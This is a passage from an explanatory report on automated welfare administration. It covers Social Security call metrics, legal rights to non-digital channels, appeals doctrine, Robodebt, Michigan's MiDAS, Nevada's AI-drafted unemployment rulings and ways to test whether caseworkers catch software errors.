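At a hearing a year later, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks count as zero wait time and said they generally came within 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. The 30-minute figure is plausible given the trend in 2025, but outsiders can't easily check it because the agency removed the callback wait from its public performance page that July.

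Abandoned calls also distort the average, because everyone who gives up shortens the queue for those who remain. The average can therefore improve when more people hang up. The 25 million unanswered calls came from fewer than 25 million people, since many will have tried again. The agency also cancels any callbacks left over at the end of the day, so those callers have to start again.

Calls that automation handles also leave the queue. A chatbot that correctly explains how to replace a card helps both the caller and the people still waiting, but if it answers the wrong question and the caller hangs up, the agency may still count the call as served. The survey that asks callers whether their problem was solved goes only to those who spoke to an employee. In 2025, 87 percent of those who answered that question said the first contact had solved it, but no comparable figure exists for automated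 calls.

The agency's claim that it served 65 percent more callers in 2025 than in 2024 needs the same care. The increase came entirely from automated calls. Subtracting those from the total leaves about 33 million calls answered by employees in 2025, down from about 37 million in 2024. The comparison is rough because the inspector general didn't audit the 2024 figures and because, for part of 2025, the agency counted automated responses when it should have counted calls.

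### Offices, appointments and borrowed staff

The number of employees available for the national line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the telephones, which helped reduce the average speed of answer from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. These employees do no field office work on the days they answer calls. Managers told the inspector general that they hadn't seen any major problems in the offices as a result, but the audit didn't examine office workloads.

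According to Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026), the Social Security Administration has reassigned more than 2,000 employees, including some who used to process claims, to the phone line. Bisignano described this as "putting people where the work is". It is hard to tell whether callers to the field offices now wait longer. The agency warns that their waiting times from before 2026 aren't comparable with later ones, because the telephone system changed.

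The longer waits may have moved to other parts of the process. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports that 911,000 first-time disability claims were awaiting a decision at the end of September 2026, up from 853,000 in a June update. State examiners judge most of the evidence in these claims, so the telephone reassignments can't fully explain the increase. First decisions also took 24 days less than a year earlier.

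The agency and claimants' representatives disagree about whether people can walk into an office without an appointment. Bisignano says they can, and he has accused his predecessor, Martin O'Malley, of turning people away, which O'Malley denies. Some representatives told researchers that offices now often require appointments and that they couldn't get through by telephone to make one, according to IBTimes UK. Practice probably varies between offices. Federal News Network's *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports Bisignano's assurance that no field offices have closed, but also lists offices the union considers severely understaffed, including those in Havre, Montana, and Pierre, South Dakota. Deshpande and Li's results suggest that an office too crowded to help people may deter applicants much as a closed one does.

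The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an advocacy group, interviewed 52 lawyers and disability specialists. According to Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026), they complained that the telephone agent misunderstands callers and that many clients can't open an online account, which requires an email address, a postal address and a facial scan. The agency called the research biased. Even if these clients are unusual, they are the people who most need a field office.

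### The case for digital channels

In 2025 about 4,500 employees answered 33 million calls, or roughly 7,300 each. At that rate, the agency would have needed nearly 4,800 more people to answer the 35 million calls that automation handled. This estimate overstates how much staff work automation saved, because many of the automated calls were short and some did not solve the caller's problem. Even so, the agency could not plausibly fund enough staff to answer every question about when a payment arrives.

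Digital channels can also help people who never use them. In the field office study, crowding discouraged people more than distance did, so each person who finishes online makes it easier for somebody else to see a caseworker. This works only if the agency doesn't cut caseworker posts as fast as visits fall.

For many claimants, the website is better. Denise can upload a pay slip at eleven at night without losing an hour's wages. After Social Security stopped taking its online accounts down for 29 hours a week, people logged in more than ten million additional times over a year. A deaf claimant may prefer a web form to even a quickly answered telephone line.

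Some people also want privacy. In a small town, the person at the next desk in the benefit office may be a neighbour. A claimant who is ashamed of needing help may find it easier to type that she has run out of food than to say it across a counter. Staff who receive a form also can't react to her accent or clothes.

Agencies can gain all of these advantages while keeping the other routes open. Los Angeles got its results by combining an online application with a person who answered the telephone.

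### Legal rights to another route

Some countries give people a legal right to use services in person, by telephone or by post instead of online. In the United States, federal rules require states to accept Medicaid applications in all three ways as well as online. These rights are usually narrower than they first appear.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in June 2022 that the government may require people to use an online service only if those people keep normal access to the public service and can exercise their rights. The case concerned residence permits. Because those applications are complicated and the consequences serious, the court required the government to help people who struggle with the website and to provide an alternative for anyone who still couldn't use it because of its design or how it worked. Under that ruling, someone locked out by a faulty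 identity check would have a strong argument for an alternative, but someone who merely prefers to talk to a person wouldn't. The court might require less for a benefit with simpler forms.

France also has about 2,800 France services offices, where staff help people deal with the family benefits agency, the health insurer, the tax office and other bodies. Many are in small towns that had lost their public offices. The staff can help someone fill in a form or contact the right agency, but they can't decide claims.

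The Brussels region went further in an ordinance on digital administration. As passed in January 2024, it obliged regional and local authorities to keep in-person, telephone and postal contact alongside their online services, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. A municipality short of money may be tempted to rely on that exception. The ordinance also can't bind the federal agencies responsible for Belgian pensions and unemployment benefit.

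Denmark has sent official letters to a digital mailbox by default since 2014. People can apply to their municipality for an exemption if, for example, they have a disability that stops them from using the mailbox, have no computer at home or can't get a digital ID. Those who are exempted get paper letters, but they aren't entitled to speak to a caseworker as a result. People also have to know that they need an exemption. A letter legally arrives when it becomes available in the mailbox, so someone who never opens the mailbox can miss a deadline.

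In the Netherlands, an amendment to general administrative law took effect in January 2026. It gives people the right to send official messages electronically, generally lets them keep using paper, and requires authorities to provide suitable support. It does not specify how much support is suitable. In 2024 the government also consulted on a bill, prompted partly by the childcare benefits scandal, that was meant to make it easier to reach an official and correct mistakes.

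A claimant could exercise every one of these rights and still not speak to someone who can change the decision. Whether they do depends on how the agency designs its service.

### Getting through to a person

Few of the following designs have been tested individually in a benefit agency, so the evidence for most of them is indirect.

Offering callers a person at the first step, before they have to explain their problem to a machine, prevents those with speech impairments, strong accents or unusual problems from getting stuck. The number of extra staff needed depends on how many other callers accept the offer. If a tenth of the callers whom Social Security's automation served in 2025 had chosen an employee, the agency would have needed nearly 500 more staff. The evidence that callers get stuck comes from interviews with their representatives, which can't show how many do.

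An agency can also set triggers that transfer a claimant from an automated channel to a member of staff. Good triggers are events that the system can observe reliably, such as two failed identity checks or a deadline that expires the next day. If 80 out of every 1,000 applicants fail an identity check twice and each transfer takes 20 minutes of staff time, the agency needs about 27 staff hours per 1,000 applicants. A vaguer trigger, such as a chatbot's estimate that someone sounds distressed, will produce more false alarms and miss people who need help but stay calm.

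When a claimant is handed over to a person, whoever answers should have the file, so that they can see what the claimant entered and where the process failed. This requires a link between the telephone system and the case file, and careful limits on who can read the transcript. Sharing the file saves time for both staff and claimants, because claimants don't have to repeat their story. Social Security told its inspector general that employees on the national line don't transfer callers to one another. A caller who needs a different employee presumably has to start again. Indiana's call centres provide some evidence that this causes harm, though the evidence doesn't isolate the effect.

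Callbacks are cheap and popular, but the agency usually chooses when to call, which was also the fault of the old interview system in Los Angeles. Social Security's system stops after three attempts. An agency could offer claimants a choice of times and keep unanswered requests open until the next day, but it would lose some staff time to missed appointments. The Los Angeles experiment is the best evidence that letting claimants choose the time is worthwhile, though it tested incoming calls rather than booked callbacks.

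### After someone answers

The authority given to telephone staff matters a great deal. An employee who can correct the entry in Denise's case might save her an appeal, while one who can only read out the screen will tell her what she already knows, that her benefit has fallen. Employees who can make corrections cost more to train, and in SNAP only merit staff may decide eligibility. The Los Angeles line used ordinary caseworkers who could conduct the required interview during the call, which may explain why so many applicants got an answer within five days.

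Claimants with a named caseworker do not have to explain everything again, and someone is more likely to notice when a figure looks wrong. But they also wait longer on the phone, because one caseworker may sit idle while another has a queue. Suppose two caseworkers each get five calls an hour at random times and can handle six. In a standard queueing model, callers wait an average of 50 minutes if each caseworker answers only her own claimants, but 23 minutes if the two share the calls. A sensible compromise is to give people with complicated claims a named caseworker, with a colleague as backup, and let everyone else use a shared line. Because close relationships with clients can also invite fraud, someone else should occasionally check the files.

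An agency can give claimants who use paper as much time as those who use its website, at almost no expense and with only a few days' delay. If it allows 14 days to send evidence and the post takes three days each way, a claimant who uses paper has eight days while one who uses the website has 14. The agency can count the 14 days from when the letter should arrive and accept evidence posted by the deadline. Where money is at stake, it can also treat the date of first contact as the date of the claim. No one seems to have measured how many refusals these changes would prevent, but they remove a penalty unrelated to entitlement.

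Some people who won't call the agency may accept help from a library, clinic or food bank they already visit. This saves the agency some staff time, but the host organisation needs training, a private room and usually money. Research on enrolment help, including the SNAP experiment that Deshpande and Li cite, shows that it can bring in eligible people. It doesn't always bring in the neediest, so location matters. Helpers also need a direct line to a caseworker so they don't have to wait in the general telephone queue.

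Using an interpreter can nearly double the length of a call because everything is said twice, and the agency also pays the interpreter by the minute. Without an interpreter, a claimant may misunderstand a question about income, or bring a child to translate questions about her mother's illness. Los Angeles assigned applicants to caseworkers who spoke their preferred language, which avoids the delay but is practical only for common languages. There is little experimental evidence on interpreters in benefit offices. The argument for them is that a caseworker can't establish the facts by interviewing a claimant in a language the claimant doesn't understand.

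### When the identity check fails

Walter, another invented claimant, is 58 and has kidney disease. He sleeps on his sister's sofa and has a push-button phone with prepaid minutes. On 28 April he goes to a library to claim SSI online. The website prompts him to photograph his face and driving licence with a smartphone. A librarian lends him hers, but his face has swollen since the licence photo and the check fails twice.

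The website directs him to the national line. When he says that the website won't accept his face, the automated agent instead explains how to replace a Social Security card. He hangs up. The next day he calls again, asks for a person and accepts a callback. The call comes while he is on dialysis and can't answer, and the system drops his request after the third attempt. He finally reaches an employee on 20 May.

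Social Security could count his first call as served by automation, and it counts the second as abandoned. Neither adds any time to the published average. But SSI doesn't pay for the months before someone claims. If the agency treats 20 May as the date of his claim, his payments can start in June rather than May, which costs him up to $994, the maximum federal payment for one person in 2026.

With a better design, the website shows Walter a reference number and a direct telephone number after the second failed check, and he calls from the library. Maria, the caseworker who answers, sees that the photo didn't match and doesn't ask him to start again. She records 28 April as the date of his enquiry. Federal rules already allow an enquiry about SSI to fix the date of a claim, provided that someone records it and the person files within 60 days of the agency's notice.

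Maria still has to establish who he is. Identity thieves could easily exploit a weaker check for people who fail the online one, so the alternative must be just as strict but not require a smartphone. She books him a visit to the field office on a day when he has no dialysis and tells him which documents to bring. An employee there compares his face with the licence, asks about the swelling and accepts the match. Maria puts her name and direct number on the appointment letter, which goes to his sister's address.

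The call takes 20 minutes and the visit takes 15. The first route also used staff time, since an employee still had to take Walter's claim in May, and he lost a month of benefits. In March 2025 Social Security announced that many people who couldn't prove their identity online would have to go to an office, then abandoned most of the plan within weeks after an outcry. An office visit is a reasonable fallback for Walter because Maria arranged it, but requiring one could end the claim of someone who can't get through to make an appointment.

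## Correcting a decision after it has been made

Without Maria's help, Walter loses a month of SSI, and his only remedy is to appeal. Whoever handles the appeal may be the first person to ask what happened on 28 April. The same is true for other claimants when a computer refuses, cuts or reclaims their benefit and no caseworker opens the file, because a person reviews the decision only if the claimant asks.

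### From the notice to the hearing

Every appeal depends on a notice, the letter or online message that informs the claimant of the decision. A notice that said only "your income has changed" would not help Denise, whose income changes every week. If it said "Social Security, $900 a month", she would see the mistake and know to look for the letter in her kitchen drawer.

SNAP recipients usually get at least ten days' warning of a cut and have 90 days to ask for a hearing. If they ask before the cut takes effect, they normally keep their current payment until the state decides, which it should do within 60 days. Suppose Denise's payment is being cut from $460 a month to $190. If she waits until day 20 to ask, she gets the lower amount in the meantime and is $540 short after two months, though the state must repay her if she wins. If she asks early enough to keep the $460 but loses after two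 months, she owes the state $540. Someone who is right but unsure of it may not want to risk that debt. First-time applicants have no payment to continue, so they receive no benefits while they wait.

In many systems, claimants must ask the agency to reconsider before they can appeal to an independent body. This can be quick, since an official who opens the file may spot a misread document in minutes, but it also discourages people from appealing. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calls internal review a known barrier to reaching Australia's tribunal, especially when it takes much longer than the 49 days the department allows. A second refusal from the same agency can look final to someone who has never heard of the tribunal.

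At an independent hearing, a judge or tribunal member normally considers the claim from the beginning. The claimant can speak and submit new documents, and the tribunal can replace the original decision with its own. Few claimants reach a hearing. The percentages in this table are invented, but none is extreme.

| Stage | Wrong decisions still in the process | Corrected at this stage |
|---|---|---|
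| The agency sends a notice | 1,000 | – |
| 80% of claimants open it in time | 800 | – |
| 60% of those realise it is wrong | 480 | – |
| Half of those ask for reconsideration, which corrects a quarter | 240 | 60 |
| 40% of those refused again go to a hearing, which corrects 60% | 72 | 43 |

The process corrects 103 of the 1,000 wrong decisions. If every hearing reached the right decision, it would still correct only 132. If every claimant opened the notice and understood the error, and nothing else changed, it would correct 215. An agency that wants appeals to correct more of its mistakes should therefore probably improve its notices first.

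### Goldberg v. Kelly

The American right to keep some benefits during an appeal goes back to the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after letting the family send a written statement to a senior official, but the family could get a full hearing only after the money had stopped. The court ruled, by five votes to three, that the constitutional guarantee of due process required a hearing before payments stopped.

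Justice William Brennan reasoned that welfare pays for food, housing and medical care, so an eligible person who loses it may have nothing to live on while she waits. She also has to spend her time finding food instead of arguing with the agency. Brennan thought the risk of leaving an eligible family destitute mattered more than the money the city would save by stopping payments sooner.

He also explained why a written statement wasn't enough. Many recipients couldn't write one effectively or pay somebody to do it, and they couldn't use a letter to respond to an official's concerns as they came up. The caseworker couldn't present the recipient's side either, because the caseworker had gathered the facts against them.

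The court therefore required timely notice with reasons, and a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state didn't have to pay for one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons based on the law and the evidence at the hearing. An official who merely repeats a computer's finding would struggle to give such reasons.

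Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that agencies unable to stop payments quickly would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. The objection has some force because the ruling concerned people already on welfare, and longer investigations could harm applicants who have no income.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years after *Goldberg*, the court limited the right to a hearing before benefits stop. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. After reviewing a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from doctors, the state agency that assessed his disability concluded that he had recovered. It gave him a summary of its evidence and let him reply in writing, and then his payments stopped. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before that happened.

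In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court ruled against him and set out what judges should weigh when someone claims a right to more procedure:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how far the extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administration

Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so the court thought someone who lost them would usually suffer less than a family that lost welfare. It also thought a hearing in person mattered less when the evidence was doctors' reports than when somebody's honesty was in dispute. Brennan, now dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family had been sleeping in one bed. Congress later let people whose disability benefits are stopped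 on medical grounds keep receiving them until a judge decides their appeal, if they ask within ten days.

The test can be written as a calculation, although courts don't apply it that way. Suppose a hearing before payments stop would reduce wrong terminations from 10 percent of cases to 4 percent, and each wrong termination does $5,000 of harm. The hearing is then worth 0.06 × $5,000, or $300 per case. The result depends heavily on the error rate, which agencies seldom measure.

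The court tried to estimate it from appeals. Judges reversed 58.6 percent of the disability decisions that reached a hearing. The court considered this figure misleading and preferred the share of all decisions against claimants that were reversed, which was 12.2 percent. About three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, and the rest, 3.3 percent of all decisions against claimants, came at hearings. If the percentages all describe the same decisions, this is what happened to every thousand.

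| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reversed at reconsideration | 89 |
| Reversed at a hearing | 33 |
| Upheld at a hearing | 23 |
| Not reversed at reconsideration and never reached a hearing | 855 |

The court called 12.2 percent the overall rate of error. That is right only if all 855 decisions in the last row were correct, which nobody had checked. If a tenth of them were wrong, the true error rate was about 21 percent. The 58.6 percent is no better an estimate, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist. A low appeal rate could mean that the agency decides well, or that people miss the deadline, don't understand the letter or are too ill to appeal.

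### How averaging created debts in Australia

Australia has since had a case in which so many decisions were wrong that they clearly included some that people didn't appeal. In 2015 the government began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. It compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The declared figures covered fortnights, because benefits depended on each fortnight's income, while the tax figures could cover a whole year. The scheme spread the year's earnings evenly across its fortnights.

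Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the second half. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Receives benefit | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparently undeclared while on benefit | – | A$1,000 per fortnight |

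Averaging makes it look as if the recipient hid A$13,000 of income, or A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the real rule, in which benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$450 each fortnight. She gets a bill for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be assessed wrongly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

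The agency had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Its computers found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of them. Carney describes Robodebt as little more than this process without the human investigation. The scheme could then raise 20,000 debts a week instead of 20,000 a year.

Removing the investigators also meant that staff no longer needed evidence of an overpayment. Instead, people had to go online and disprove one, sometimes with pay slips more than five years old. If they couldn't, the agency used the average. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, said in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that this "effectively shifted the onus" onto benefit recipients. The woman in the example would have found it particularly hard, because employers don't issue pay slips for fortnights without work.

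The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

### Two hundred rulings that changed nothing

Only about one in 2,000 of those debts, or roughly 400 in all, reached the external tribunal. By the reasoning in *Mathews*, so few successful challenges would have suggested a very low error rate.

Claimants who did reach the tribunal often won. Carney counts around 210 tribunal decisions that found the debts unlawful, and the government appealed none of them. The first level of the tribunal sat in private and didn't publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that applied to everyone. By accepting each defeat, the government cancelled one person's debt and kept collecting the rest. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that later investigated the scheme, found that this was deliberate. The department also avoided or delayed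 issuing the formal final decision that people needed to go to the tribunal.

Other checks also failed. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, left doubts about the scheme's legality out of published reports. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019. That month, the government accepted a Federal Court order declaring that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, in a case that Victoria Legal Aid had supported.

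The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a settlement with another A$475 million in compensation, almost seven years after the government conceded that averaging was unlawful.

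### What Australia has changed

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal in October 2024. Its president can refer a problem that affects many people to ministers, the department concerned or the Administrative Review Council, a body that oversees how the government handles challenges to its decisions. An agency must report within three months what it has done about a referral. The tribunal can also send important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. It can publish anonymised decisions.

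These powers address the weakness that let the government lose 210 times in private, but they work only if the tribunal uses them. The tribunal had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Second-level social security hearings used to be public but are now private.

The first referral concerned another income error. For years, the agency's systems had assigned earnings to the wrong fortnight when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, which caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. After an authoritative tribunal ruling in 2024, officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, a clear improvement on Robodebt. The tribunal's president referred the problem to the council that December, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament eventually settled the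 matter with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme.

Appeals did not uncover another fault. In April 2022 a change in the law made it optional to cancel a jobseeker's payments for certain breaches of the rules, but the department's software kept cancelling them automatically. The ombudsman found that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem. In December 2025 the department promised that staff would always be involved in these penalties.

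By mid-2026, the government had not carried out two of the Royal Commission's main recommendations, which were to create a legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to audit them. In July it promised to develop a framework but gave little detail. It has refused to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which helped hide how Robodebt worked. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use personal information in certain automated decisions, but not to explain how the software reaches them. Carney concludes that Australia now protects individuals better but still has no reliable way to stop a faulty system quickly.

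### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but with a more serious accusation, fraud. In 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with their employers' records. The system treated even minor discrepancies as possible fraud and gave claimants ten days to answer questions about them. Many of the questions went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant did not reply, the system could make a fraud finding without staff examining the case, and the claimant then had 30 days to appeal.

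MiDAS also averaged earnings, which could create the discrepancies it then treated as suspicious. Even a real discrepancy doesn't prove fraud, because fraud requires deliberately misleading the agency.

The agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in the first two years and demanded about five times what it had paid them in benefits. A state review, which States Newsroom attributes to Michigan's Auditor General, concluded that 93 percent of some 22,000 fraud findings didn't involve fraud.

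The agency later reviewed all its findings from the period and determined that about 85 percent of those made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap. But staff still accused many innocent people, perhaps because they started from the same records and the same presumption of guilt.

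Claimants sued in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state then agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

### A finding that nobody can explain

Michele Gilman, the law professor who criticised Michigan's newer SNAP case reader, told States Newsroom that an appeal to an administrative law judge was the only way to get a person to look at a MiDAS case. She said this review was meaningless because nobody could explain the system's findings.

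Suppose the agency accuses a man of hiding $1,200 of weekly earnings. If the file shows that software took $15,600 from a quarterly report and divided it by 13, he can bring one pay slip showing that he earned nothing in the disputed week. But if the file contains only the word "misrepresentation", he doesn't know which week, employer or figure to dispute, and the judge can't test the calculation.

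A claimant who can't get an explanation could still win if the agency has to prove its accusation, since an unexplained finding proves very little. The hearing fails when the judge presumes the system was right or expects the claimant to disprove its finding. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove debts calculated by a method the government kept secret. Even the lawyers who took the scheme to the Federal Court couldn't find out exactly how it worked.

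*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms in benefits, hiring, housing and other fields. Among finished disputes, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they got at least some evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they got none. This large gap is not a reliable measure of how much the evidence helped, because one researcher classified every case, lawyers tend to take cases they expect to win, and the sample probably missed many ordinary benefit appeals. The study also counted challengers as having some evidence if they could make specific claims about a system, so the classification may partly reflect how strong their case already was.

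Stewart proposes letting people change an input and see whether the result changes. This test suits benefit calculations well. If the woman in the Robodebt example had entered her actual earnings for each fortnight, the debt would have disappeared, and a tribunal would have seen that averaging had created it, without her needing the software's code. The test would be less useful for a fraud score based on hundreds of variables, because a person wouldn't know which ones to change.

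### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada's unemployment agency has bought software to help decide appeals. A referee, a state employee who acts much like a judge, holds the hearing on Zoom. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a Google system then compares the transcript with earlier cases and state and federal law, and recommends a decision for the referee to check.

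The state approved the contract in August 2024, when it had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding. The project costs $2.6 million in total. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency would start using the tool within weeks and that the pandemic backlog had subsided. A later opinion column by Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, describes the tool as already in use, but this isn't firm confirmation that referees are using it on live appeals.

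The tool would save less time than it first appears to, because a referee has to check its drafts. Officials say it can produce a ruling in 5 minutes, while a referee working alone takes between 10 minutes and several hours. Checking the draft adds 10 to 30 minutes. A simple case that used to take 10 minutes would therefore take at least 15, while a three-hour case might take 35. Nearly all the savings come from complicated appeals, where the referee most needs time to think.

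The contract requires the tool's draft rulings to be correct in nine cases out of ten, as judged by state workers. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and claimants would depend on referees to catch the errors. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked some documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed and the tool would not make final decisions.

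Unlike many caseworkers who check software, Nevada's referees have heard the claimant speak, so they may notice that a draft has misunderstood her. But a fluent draft can influence how a referee remembers and weighs the testimony. State senator Skip Daly predicted that staff would "get used to it" and then "get comfortable with it". In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, Driscoll adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck.

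Claimants don't have to consent to the tool, and Driscoll says it is unclear whether the agency will tell them about it. If the tool's draft leaves out a document, a claimant who thinks the referee wrote the ruling may assume the referee read the document and rejected it. The agency could reduce this risk by having referees note their own conclusion before they see the draft, and by attaching the draft to the final ruling.

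### Whether appeals are enough

The case for relying on appeals is largely that they direct staff time to where it does the most good. Properly checking 10,000 decisions at 25 minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, while hearing 100 appeals at three hours each would take 300. Claimants are also well placed to notice mistakes in their own cases, and a tribunal is more independent than a caseworker whose manager bought the software. Having staff check every file makes little sense where a decision can only increase or continue a payment.

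The argument is much weaker when software can take money away. A successful appeal can restore Denise's $540, but not the meals she missed or the late fee on her rent. Continuing the payment during the appeal solves most of this problem for people who appeal in time. It doesn't help first-time applicants or people like Eldridge before Congress changed the rules.

Low use of appeals is harder to fix. Many people who miss a notice or a deadline are among those who need the money most. Better notices and free legal help would bring more of them to a hearing. But if one person in 2,000 appeals, a twentyfold increase would still leave 99 percent of people not appealing.

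More appeals would not necessarily correct a system-wide error. Each Robodebt ruling applied to one person's debt, while the scheme could raise 20,000 new debts in a week. Caseworkers in a manual system tend to make different mistakes in different files, so correcting them one at a time is reasonable. But when a software rule makes the same mistake in every similar file, an agency that corrects only one file knowingly leaves the others wrong.

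Software makes it easier to find other cases with the same error. If Denise wins her appeal, her state can search for every other case in which the system treated one deposit as a monthly benefit, and repay people who never appealed. If a tribunal could order that search and publish what the agency found, one claimant's appeal would help everyone affected by the error.

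## Testing whether human review works

Appeals reveal mistakes only after someone has lost money and complained. An agency can test its caseworkers to find out much earlier whether they catch the software's errors, but policies that call for human review rarely require such tests.

### Green's argument

In 2022 Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 required that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to show before launch that people could work well with the tool.

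All these policies rely on somebody noticing when the software is wrong, and Green argues that people usually can't. In most of the research he reviews, people follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that managers install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine's work.

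Green also argues that requiring human review does harm when reviewers can't catch the errors, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It then upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, so Green thinks the court should have asked whether this one was good enough to justify changing a sentence. The EDPS adds that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly when they expect staff to catch errors.

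Requiring human review also shifts blame to the staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but the chief and the vendors had given them the system. Green thinks this problem would remain even if reviewers were reliable, because leaders could still blame them when something went wrong.

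He would keep review, but he wants an agency to justify the tool first by showing that the decision needs little individual discretion and that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is poor, staff should decide alone. If only one of these is true, staff should still decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps them. By this test, a rules engine could add up Denise's pay slips with little supervision, but a score that estimates her honesty would need much better evidence.

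The agency would then run experiments with people using the tool, starting with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then its own staff. It would adopt the tool only if the results suggested that staff could oversee it and would make better decisions with it. Finally, it would publish its case for the tool and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this last step for surveillance technology. City departments can't use the technology until the council has discussed a published report at an open meeting and voted.

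### What review may be for besides accuracy

Green judges review mainly by whether it leads to better decisions. One reply is that a claimant can reasonably want a person to consider her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Green himself cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context. Green also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Review also matters for responsibility, because someone who stops a family's food assistance ought to be able to say that she decided it and why, and software can't answer for a decision in that way.

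Ruth approved the cut in under a minute, though, and Denise got neither a hearing nor access to anyone who could explain the decision. Dignity is therefore a reason to have real review, and an agency that justifies its review this way should test whether claimants are treated with dignity, by asking them whether they could speak to the reviewer and asking reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions a month later. Dignity has limits as a justification, since a courteous conversation does little for someone who then can't buy food.

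Another reply is that Green's evidence may be too pessimistic for benefits, because much of it comes from people making predictions, while a caseworker can often look up the answer. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and a benefit office with good records might do at least as well. But the office would have to measure how well its caseworkers catch errors to find out, so this objection supports his demand for tests.

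The cost of testing is a more practical difficulty. A small county can't easily run experiments, but states that buy the same product could share the tests. If only new software has to pass a test, a bad manual process can continue indefinitely, so any fair test should also measure how often staff make mistakes without the software.

### Planting errors

The most direct test uses files for which the agency already knows the correct answer. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

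A test team copies closed claims, changes the personal details and inserts the kinds of errors the software makes, such as a back payment entered as monthly income. It mixes these files into the ordinary queue and removes them before they can affect any payment. Caseworkers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. Someone on the team also has to answer the phone as the claimant, because caseworkers may call, as Ruth did to solve Denise's case. A test file with a number nobody answers would penalise the caseworkers who check most carefully.

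Suppose the team plants 200 wrong recommendations and caseworkers correct 80 of them, a catch rate of 40 percent. A different 200 files would have given a somewhat different result, so the agency should report a range:

$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200}} \approx 0.40 \pm 0.07$$

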